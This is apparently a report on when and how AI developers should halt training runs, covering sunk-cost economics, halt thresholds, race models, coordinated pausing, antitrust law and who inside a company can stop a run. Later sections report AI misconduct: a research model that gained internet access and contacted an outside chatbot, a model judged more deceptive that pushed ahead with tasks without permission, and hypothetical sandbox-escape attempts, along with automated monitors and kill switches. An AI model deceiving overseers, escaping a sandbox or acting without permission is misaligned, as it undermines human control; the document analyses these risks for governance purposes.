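Some economists think the usual advice to ignore sunk costs is too simple. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that past spending can rationally influence a decision because it carries information, affects reputation or leaves less money and time for alternatives.

All three reasons could apply to a training run. A company that has spent $400 million has learned a lot about whether the run works. If it has fixed the worst technical faults, the rest may go more smoothly than a new run would. A company that often abandons projects may struggle to attract researchers and investors. And if the $400 million was most of its money, it may be unable to pay for a replacement, which makes the present model more valuable to it.

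A better chance of success, damage to the company's reputation and the lack of an affordable alternative all concern the future, so the company can include them in the forward-looking rule. It should then estimate how large each one is. Having already spent $400 million does not belong in the calculation, but being unable to afford to train the model again for two years may. Reputation can also favour a halt, since customers and regulators may trust a company more if it has shown that it will stop.

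*Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) proposes a further explanation, that sunk-cost bias arises from limits on how much people can remember. Someone who has forgotten exactly why a project looked promising can treat a large early investment as a sign that there was a good reason for it. A developer can avoid relying on that sign by recording, before the run starts, what it expects the model to be worth and why. If the original case depended on a six-month lead over a rival that has since caught up, the developer will see from the record that this reason no longer applies.

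### The probability at which a halt pays

Companies usually consider a safety halt while the danger is still uncertain. If *p* is the probability of a harm that the halt would prevent, *D* the size of that harm and *C* the cost of the halt, halting pays when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*. Dividing both sides by *D* gives the threshold:

*probability of preventable harm > cost of the halt ÷ size of the harm*

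If a halt costs $80 million and the harm would cost $10 billion, the threshold is 0.8%. The company should halt if it thinks there is more than about a 1 in 125 chance that halting will prevent the harm. The next table gives the threshold for other harms, and for the low and high cost estimates given earlier for a 14-day halt, $54 million and $350 million.

| Cost of the halt | $1 billion harm | $10 billion harm | $100 billion harm |
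|---|---|---|---|
| $54 million | 5.4% | 0.54% | 0.054% |
| $80 million | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| $350 million | 35% | 3.5% | 0.35% |

Only the preventable part of a risk counts in favor of a pause. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion harm, and a two-week pause would give engineers time to remove only a quarter of that risk. The pause would prevent an expected $50 million of harm (0.5% of $10 billion), so it is not worth $80 million. A longer pause or abandoning the run might be worth its cost, because it could remove more of the risk.

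A company also has to decide whose losses to count. If it would pay only $1 billion of a $10 billion harm, through lawsuits and lost business, its threshold for the $80 million halt is an 8% probability of harm, ten times the 0.8% threshold for society as a whole. At probabilities between the two, continuing would save the company money but impose an expected loss on other people larger than that saving. Some harms, such as mass deaths, have no convincing price, so a company may reasonably set a fixed limit on their probability, whatever the halt costs.

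When experts disagree about the probability, the average of their estimates is a better guide than the most popular one. If the company is 90% confident that the risk is negligible but gives a 10% chance to an analysis that puts it at one in ten, the overall probability is about 1%. That is above the threshold, even though the company thinks the analysis is probably wrong.

The same thing can happen with a test. Suppose one model in 500 at this stage would go on to cause the $10 billion harm unless someone stopped it. A test catches 80% of those models but also flags 5% of the safe ones. Among 100,000 models, 200 would be dangerous and the test would catch 160 of them. It would also wrongly flag 4,990 of the 99,800 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 3.1% chance of being dangerous. About 97% of alarms would be false, yet the company should still halt, because 3.1% is almost four times the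 threshold. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.04% and the run can continue. OpenAI restricted work on Astra on the basis of preliminary evidence, which is consistent with acting at a fairly low probability.

### Writing the rule before the run

A stopping rule is a condition, written before the run, under which the company must halt it. The probability threshold can help the company choose this condition, but staff need something they can observe. In an RL run, for example, a company might test the model after each fifth of the planned training by having it make 2,000 attempts at tasks in a simulated network. The rule would state how many escape attempts trigger a halt, which jobs must stop and how soon. It should also cover tests that fail to run or give unclear results, since a team under pressure could otherwise treat missing evidence as evidence of safety.

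The company should also write down the estimates behind the rule: the value of the model, the cost of a halt and the size of the harm. It can then revise them openly if circumstances change. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether a later exception reflects new information or a wish to finish the run.

Testing the model several times raises the chance of a false result, as it does in clinical trials. A trial's monitoring committee may examine the results at intervals to see whether the trial should end early. A single test is commonly held to the 5% level, meaning that if there is no real difference, chance alone will produce an apparent one 5% of the time. If the committee looks at the accumulating data five times and applies the 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false result rises to about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%.

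The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which statisticians developed for clinical trials in 1979, corrects for this by demanding much stronger evidence at the early looks. It uses a test statistic, *z*, which measures how many standard errors the result is from what one would expect if there were no difference. For *K* equally spaced looks, the value needed at look *k* is

*z = c × √(K ÷ k)*

where *c* is a constant that keeps the total chance of a false result at the chosen level. For five looks and a total of 5%, *c* is 2.04.

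| Look | *z* needed without correction | *z* needed with O'Brien–Fleming | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.96 | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The last look requires only slightly more evidence than an ordinary single test, so a trial that runs to the end loses little of its ability to detect a real effect. These figures are for a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. A developer that cares only whether its new model is worse than the old one would use a one-sided test, where repeated looks cause the same problem.

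In a drug trial, the drug stays the same, so early and later patients help answer the same question, but a model changes between checkpoints during training. If it starts trying to escape its sandbox only after the third test, pooling the new results with three sets of clean ones will hide the change. It is better to test each important checkpoint on fresh data. Five independent tests at the 5% level would give a false alarm in about 23% of safe runs, and setting each test at the 1% level would reduce that to about 5%.

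### The danger of avoiding false alarms

Every correction of this kind makes a real danger harder to detect at the time. Suppose a model has become more dangerous, by enough to give an average *z* of 2.5 at the second of five looks. A developer that halts at 1.96 has a 71% chance of noticing at that look. With the O'Brien–Fleming value of 3.23, the chance is 23%. The developer would very probably notice by the fifth look, as data accumulated, but by then the run would be over. Patients in a drug trial are at least under medical supervision in the meantime, whereas a model in RL may spend those weeks running code and calling tools.

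The 5% level is a convention, chosen without regard to what each mistake costs. In the earlier example, a false alarm costs $80 million and a missed danger $10 billion, or 125 times as much. The company could accept up to 124 false alarms for every real danger it stopped and be no worse off. A rule designed only to keep false alarms rare would be far too strict for this company, though it might suit one whose halts cost more and whose models could do less damage.

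False alarms idle chips and may also lead people to dismiss correct warnings, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did. A company can limit the problem by responding in stages. At the rental price used earlier, stopping 100,000 chips for one day costs about $6.6 million, so a one-day pause to repeat a test is worthwhile if it has at least a 0.07% chance of preventing a $10 billion harm.

In the example of the test that flags one safe model in 20, a second alarm would raise the chance of danger from 3.1% to 34%, and the company should clearly extend the halt. A clean second result would lower the chance to 0.67%, just under the 0.8% threshold. These figures assume that the two tests are independent. If both use the same flawed simulation, the second result should change the estimate much less. Because 0.67% is so close to the threshold, the company would be wise to use a different kind of test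 before resuming.

### Remedies for escalation

How well a preset limit works depends on what it limits. The simplest limit is a budget, but Chip Heath found in experiments with real payments that people who kept to a mental budget sometimes stopped when the next payment would have been worth making. A developer that capped its run at $400 million would make this mistake with the model worth $300 million, which it could finish for another $100 million. A budget is useful for prompting a review, but the condition for halting should be based on evidence of danger or the value that remains.

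Another common proposal is to give the decision to someone who did not start the project. The replication by Dhanda and colleagues offers some support, since participants who had inherited a failing division gave it $1.42 million less than those who had chosen it. But participants who had inherited a successful division also gave it $2.47 million less, so new decision-makers in that experiment were less attached to the earlier choice whether it was good or bad. For a developer, this could mean more unnecessary halts as well as more justified ones, which may be acceptable when a missed danger does so much more harm than a false alarm.

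Outsiders are also susceptible to sunk costs. When Arkes and Blumer described the radar-proof plane as another company's project, 37 of 58 students still wanted to finish it, compared with 41 of the 48 who imagined running the company themselves. Only 2 of 37 approved of starting the project from scratch. Hamzagic and colleagues found that people showed the effect about equally whether they imagined their own investment or someone else's. FORRT records a mixed outcome for a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, which tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. A newcomer should probably estimate the value of continuing before learning how much the company has spent.

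Thinking about the possible victims may also help people ignore money already spent. Hamzagic and colleagues gave participants short stories in which continuing would sometimes hurt another person. In one, a babysitter has spent $50 on cinema tickets and finds that the film is either boring or terrifying one of the children. In their first experiment, the money spent made participants more willing to continue in the harmless versions but had no significant effect in the harmful ones. A second experiment did not reproduce this difference, although a third supported it. The harm in these stories was certain and obvious, whereas a 1% chance of a future cyberattack is much easier to overlook. A developer could therefore ask for a written description of who would suffer if the warning proved correct.

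The most relevant evidence from inside a company comes from bank lending. In *Banking on Commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that escalation fell when a bank monitored its lending officers more closely or moved a troubled borrower to a different officer. But some officers avoided the intervention by refusing to downgrade a borrower's risk rating, and they became more committed to those borrowers. An AI developer could create the same incentive if the training team automatically lost control of the run when it raised a warning. Researchers might describe a strange result as a minor fault in an environment and carry on. The company can make this harder by having an automated test trigger the review and sending the results to the team and to people outside it at the same time.

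## How rivals and investors weigh against a halt

A company that halts a training run may lose customers and researchers to competitors that keep training, and one of those competitors may build the same dangerous model with fewer precautions. Researchers model this problem as a race in which going faster means taking more risk.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. In this model, halting a training run corresponds to choosing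 a higher *s*.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter μ reflects how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is large, cutting precautions rarely changes who wins.

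In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which make up 1/*n* of the total. The race reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, when these effects balance:

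*s = μ ÷ (e × n)*

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers safety because a team's own recklessness hurts it only when it wins, and with five teams, each wins one time in five.

If every team knows every capability, the leader always wins but has to keep the runner-up, which trails by a capability gap Δ, from trying to overtake. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking pays off only when *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster.

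The table applies the model's formulas to a race where μ is 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

*Probability of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

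Information usually raises the danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut precautions. But with two teams, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk falls from 56% when each team knows only its own capability to 42% when everything is public. More teams can also make the race safer when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

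### Where AI development differs from the model

The model has a single race with a finish line and one winner. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, questioned whether AI development works this way. Companies may instead be in a perpetual race, each trying to stay ahead of the others. Coming first may also matter less than people assume, since a later entrant can build on the leader's research and knows more about the market and the regulations.

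A two-week halt is much less serious in a race with no finish line, because the company can catch up. The evidence from 2026 mostly fits that kind of race, with several American developers repeatedly releasing models within a few months of one another. The main argument for expecting a finish line is that AI might soon do most of the work of improving itself, so that a small lead would grow quickly. Askell and colleagues called the case for a definite endpoint speculative. The case is less speculative now that AI does part of the research, but it is still unknown whether a short lead would become permanent.

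Another simplification is that a disaster hurts every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race of many rounds in which unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out only their own gains. A real company faces both kinds of risk. OpenAI's July break-in led to an expensive investigation and a pause at the company, while a much larger incident could harm people everywhere.

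*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how pairs of participants behave in a race with personal risks. They chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it also increased the participant's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The experiment and an accompanying model suggested that unsafe choices can come from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as from attitudes to risk. Results from a stylised game are only suggestive about companies, but they are a reason to decide how to respond to a rival's progress before the race feels close.

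Companies may still cooperate if each would rather be careful as long as the others are. Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that make this likelier:

- the companies trust one another;
- they all gain a lot from cooperating;
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not;
- a company gains little by cheating while the others cooperate;
- they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

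The length of a halt affects several of these conditions. A company that stops for two weeks loses little if its rivals carry on, so it can go first. A six-month halt would require much more trust that rivals will stop too.

### How much position a halt costs

A company's lead is its distance ahead of its nearest rival. One way to measure it is with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a company that stands still for two weeks loses about half a point to a rival that keeps going. Over six weeks, the minimum length of Anthropic's hold, the loss would be about 1.6 points, and a two-point lead would be gone in about 52 days.

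These figures overstate the loss from most halts because the company's other research continues. A better formula is

*lead lost = (rival's rate of progress − own rate during the halt) × length of the halt*

GPT-4.5's training run used nearly a quarter of OpenAI's research computing at the time. If the other three-quarters had continued to produce improvements at their usual rate, OpenAI would have lost about 0.13 points in a two-week halt instead of 0.54. This estimate crudely assumes that progress is proportional to the computing in use, but researchers can improve data, environments and training methods on smaller runs and use the results when the main run resumes. A rival would gain even less if it also halted.

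A company that pauses pretraining can keep improving its existing models. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9, in the same month it had planned to start its next pretraining run, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of the company.

Some halts set a company back in ways that the computing costs don't include. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Any of them who had been improving capabilities are no longer doing so. A delay can also slow later models if the company uses each model to help build the next. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models'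 ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase was probably due to AI's help.

WPXI also reported that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the American developers, whose lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, but only 12% to 23% of a lead of six to 12 months. A company that halts can therefore lose its place among American developers without letting Chinese developers catch up.

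An index of published results can also misstate the lead, because a company may have a stronger, unreleased model. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic still had the model during that time, so the ground it lost was commercial.

### What company policies say about rivals

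In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause training. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe", as quoted by Axios. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

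The reasoning has some support in the race model, where the danger depends only on how careful the winner is, so a careful team that drops out lets another team win. But this justifies continuing only if the company is more careful than its rivals and its halt would be long enough to change who leads. Felstead (2026) observed in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that every lab might believe it is the careful one, and so they would all keep going. A company can also use the argument as easily against a two-week pause as against a two-year one, although a two-week pause seldom changes who wins.

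In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Anthropic then put its next pretraining run on hold without waiting for other developers, but the criticism is still a fair reading of the June offer, because voluntarily delaying one run does not commit the company to delaying another.

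In its charter, by contrast, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is close to AGI and shares its values, so it has ample room to conclude that the promise does not apply.

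The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires of itself if it can confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

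The clause doesn't mention training runs, but it could shorten a halt, because a lower requirement at the Critical level, which covers development too, could allow work to resume sooner. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, and may change the clause.

### How rivals and investors responded in 2026

A few days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios presented the two companies as diverging, although Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks that summer. The companies' public positions were therefore a poor guide to what they were training.

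OpenAI later said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It also said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It gave no figure for the cost and named no customer or researcher it had lost. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the week OpenAI announced the pause, but it must have trained the model earlier, so the release is not evidence that Anthropic sped up in response.

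Investors' reactions are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and rose 15.9% on November 30, the day Amodei published his essay about the delay. That one-day rise cannot show that investors welcomed the delay. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. The delay was also already partly public. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic's offering documents had disclosed a postponement of "more than a month" in October, before the shares began trading.

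Investors could become less patient if a halt lasted longer or a rival released a much better model. Anthropic warned in its offering documents that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

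Freedman also thought that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause. If so, a halt can help a company keep staff. Amodei makes a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this conclusion and offers no figures, but the effect is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers.

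The usual objection to slowing the whole American industry is competition from China. In August 2026, the technology investor David Sacks argued that a regulator for AI would "handicap the U.S. relative to China" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei accepts part of this argument, and opposes stopping AI development outright because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He differs from Sacks on whether the American lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety. If the lead is six to 12 months, American companies could halt together for a few weeks and stay ahead, but repeated halts would use up the lead.

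### A scheme for pausing together

If all the leading developers halted at once, none would lose its place to another. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked every lab to stop its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Later that year, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed halts that begin only when a test finds something dangerous. Their scheme has five steps:

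1. The developer or an outside body tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure from the developer, from a public announcement or from a third party such as a shared auditor. They then stop the same kinds of work on similar models of their own.
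4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The scheme does not specify how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause or which models count as similar, and these definitions determine which developers would have to pause. If the scheme had been in force when OpenAI's Astra approached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a broad definition of similarity could have stopped Anthropic's Mythos as well, while a narrow one might have stopped nothing outside OpenAI.

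A shared pause may also discourage careful testing, because finding a danger would halt the developer's own work and everyone else's. Alaga and Schuett expected some developers not to run the tests. They suggested protecting whistleblowers and giving an auditor, industry body or regulator the power to inspect documents and interview staff.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this support in principle doesn't commit any lab to pausing. *Response to "Coordinated pausing"*, a LessWrong post, notes that developers may fear falling behind and would need a clear reason to accept the costs of a pause. Alaga and Schuett pass on advice that developers plan other work for the chips in case of a pause and avoid promising release dates.

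### From the "Pacing the Frontier" letter to shared limits

By August 2026, the frontier companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a July statement by senior employees of several leading labs, which may be the same document. The July statement's signatories acknowledged an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Their statement is evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure that the race models predict.

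Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on September 12. It proposed that developers give independent evaluators employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), Altman also promised to admit evaluators, but he did not promise to stop or delay any run.

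In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit how fast their computing grew, and called for public standards on when to stop a training run. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed more specifically that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, OpenAI presented shared standards as a way to keep more cautious companies from falling behind.

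OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

*perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)*

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. The measure suits pretraining, where prediction is the whole task.

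A perplexity threshold is much less suitable for RL. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between labs, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become far more capable in RL without crossing the threshold, and RL was the stage that most of the 2026 halts affected. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations. Outsiders can't check its published perplexity figures, which come from its internal code, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

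To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor what its models do. OpenAI has found this monitoring harder as models improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Pachocki published on November 22.

In his November essay, Amodei also calls for laws that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds until safety and security had improved to match. Such a law would have a further advantage over an agreement between companies, which American competition law may forbid.

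### The antitrust objection

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some agreements outright, including deals between competitors to limit output. A promise to stop developing and releasing models could look like such a deal. Felstead compared the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

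| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Joint agreement | It has promised its competitors | High, and a court might condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Its own contract with the auditor requires it | Easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still limits another's output |
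| Legal duty | The law requires it | Mostly disappears |

A court may not accept safety as a justification for an agreement to pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thought that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

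A joint pause becomes legally more difficult as it becomes more effective. Firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties make it more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement exists.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani reported that they claim the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public exchange of September 12, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They hope to represent subscribers nationwide. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation.

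The suit therefore poses little threat to halts like those of 2026, which each company presented as its own decision. The plaintiffs would also have to show that endorsing an essay amounts to an agreement, which looks difficult if the public posts are their only evidence. But the case could still make executives reluctant to discuss a joint pause. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. In June, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already conducting a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors.

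### Checking that a rival has stopped

A company that halts only if others do too needs to know whether they have. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next pretraining run or will see the run begin. A false statement in the offering documents would carry legal risk, which is a reason to believe that Anthropic postponed something, but outsiders cannot check the dates from the documents.

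Watching a data centre from outside would reveal little about whether training had stopped, because the site may use almost as much electricity as before if the company reuses the idle chips. Even a list of running jobs could be ambiguous, since reinforcement learning is mostly inference and can look like ordinary customer use. An inspector would need to check whether any job was still changing a frontier model's weights, for example by examining the scheduling records and looking for new checkpoints.

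Evaluators with employee-like access could probably verify a hold. METR has reviewed Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff, which shows that a company can give outsiders some access. Evaluators would also need a copy of the training plan dated before the decision to hold, since a run that has not started leaves no record of when it was due. And the companies would have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes, conditions that Anthropic itself has set out.

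Verifying a joint pause requires information about whether each team has stopped, whereas the information that increases danger in the race model is about how capable each team is. Keeping capabilities secret can also cause problems. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace. An evaluator could reduce both problems by confirming that a run has stopped and that a model is below an agreed threshold, without revealing its exact scores. This would also keep commercially sensitive information from competitors, though a court could still treat the underlying promises as an agreement to limit output.

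None of this yet extends across borders. Anthropic says that for a pause to be meaningful, well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not let either country inspect the other's training runs.

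## Who inside a company can order a halt

Formal authority to stop a training run tends to belong to senior people, but news of a problem usually reaches a monitor or an engineer first and the chief executive last. Real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome, often belongs to whoever controls the job, the information or the release schedule. For example, an engineer may be able to end a run from a terminal without any formal right to do so, and a vice president with a veto can't use it if they learn of the problem only after the run is over.

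### From automatic controls to the chief executive

The first level is automatic. After a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job from any further model output. A researcher or a monitoring system can order it to stop a job, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, and the order takes effect within 35 seconds. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that the monitoring system is itself a model and that such a system monitors the training of every frontier model. It covers far more activity than any person could read but has little context, so it may flag an unusual network request that staff had planned as a test.

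A mistaken automatic stop is cheap. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for an hour costs $274,000 at the rental price used earlier, and no employee has to defend the decision. OpenAI hasn't published how often Control Room stops a job by mistake. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it works again, so this kind of halt needs nobody's permission.

Control Room has less power over pretraining. CIOL lists RL, evaluations, agents' work and data processing among the activities it covers. Pretraining involves almost no inference, so refusing a job further model output would not stop it. Someone would have to halt the run another way.

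On-call staff can read the alert and the logs and act within minutes, but they may not know why the job is running or what a delay would cost. An engineer who wrongly stops a $400 million run may have to explain it to the people who decide promotions. A company can reduce this pressure by expecting on-call staff to pause a run unless they can show that the alarm is false, so that they have to justify continuing the run rather than stopping it.

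In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring system detected the model contacting an outside chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down about two and a half hours later. OpenAI described "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A faster alarm would have made little difference, because the reviewer had already acknowledged the alert.

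The head of the run knows the most about its data, environments and past faults, and can stop it almost at once. But they also have the most to lose from a mistaken stop, which would delay their own project and perhaps a release that others are counting on. The experiments on escalation suggest that people tend to favour a project they chose. Even the head of a run sees much of the work at second hand. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI inference a day at customer prices, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. For the heaviest-using tenth, the figure was above $7,000.

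A safety lead sees results from many runs and can recognise a pattern that one team would dismiss as a fault in its environment. Acting on it may take hours or days, since the lead has to gather evidence from teams that report to someone else. A lead who stops a run by mistake loses credibility, and colleagues may take the next warning less seriously.

At OpenAI, the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). In September, Jain said publicly that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes her account from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI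 still hoped to run more RL on the same base model. Safety findings stopped the product, but that is a weaker test of a safety lead's power than stopping the research behind it.

The reporting line can also weaken a safety lead. OpenAI reorganised earlier in 2026 and put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. A head of safety who halts a run in that structure is stopping work her own superiors are responsible for. She also needs enough computing to test models independently. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which it disbanded in 2024, never received the computing it was promised, according to a Fortune report cited in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

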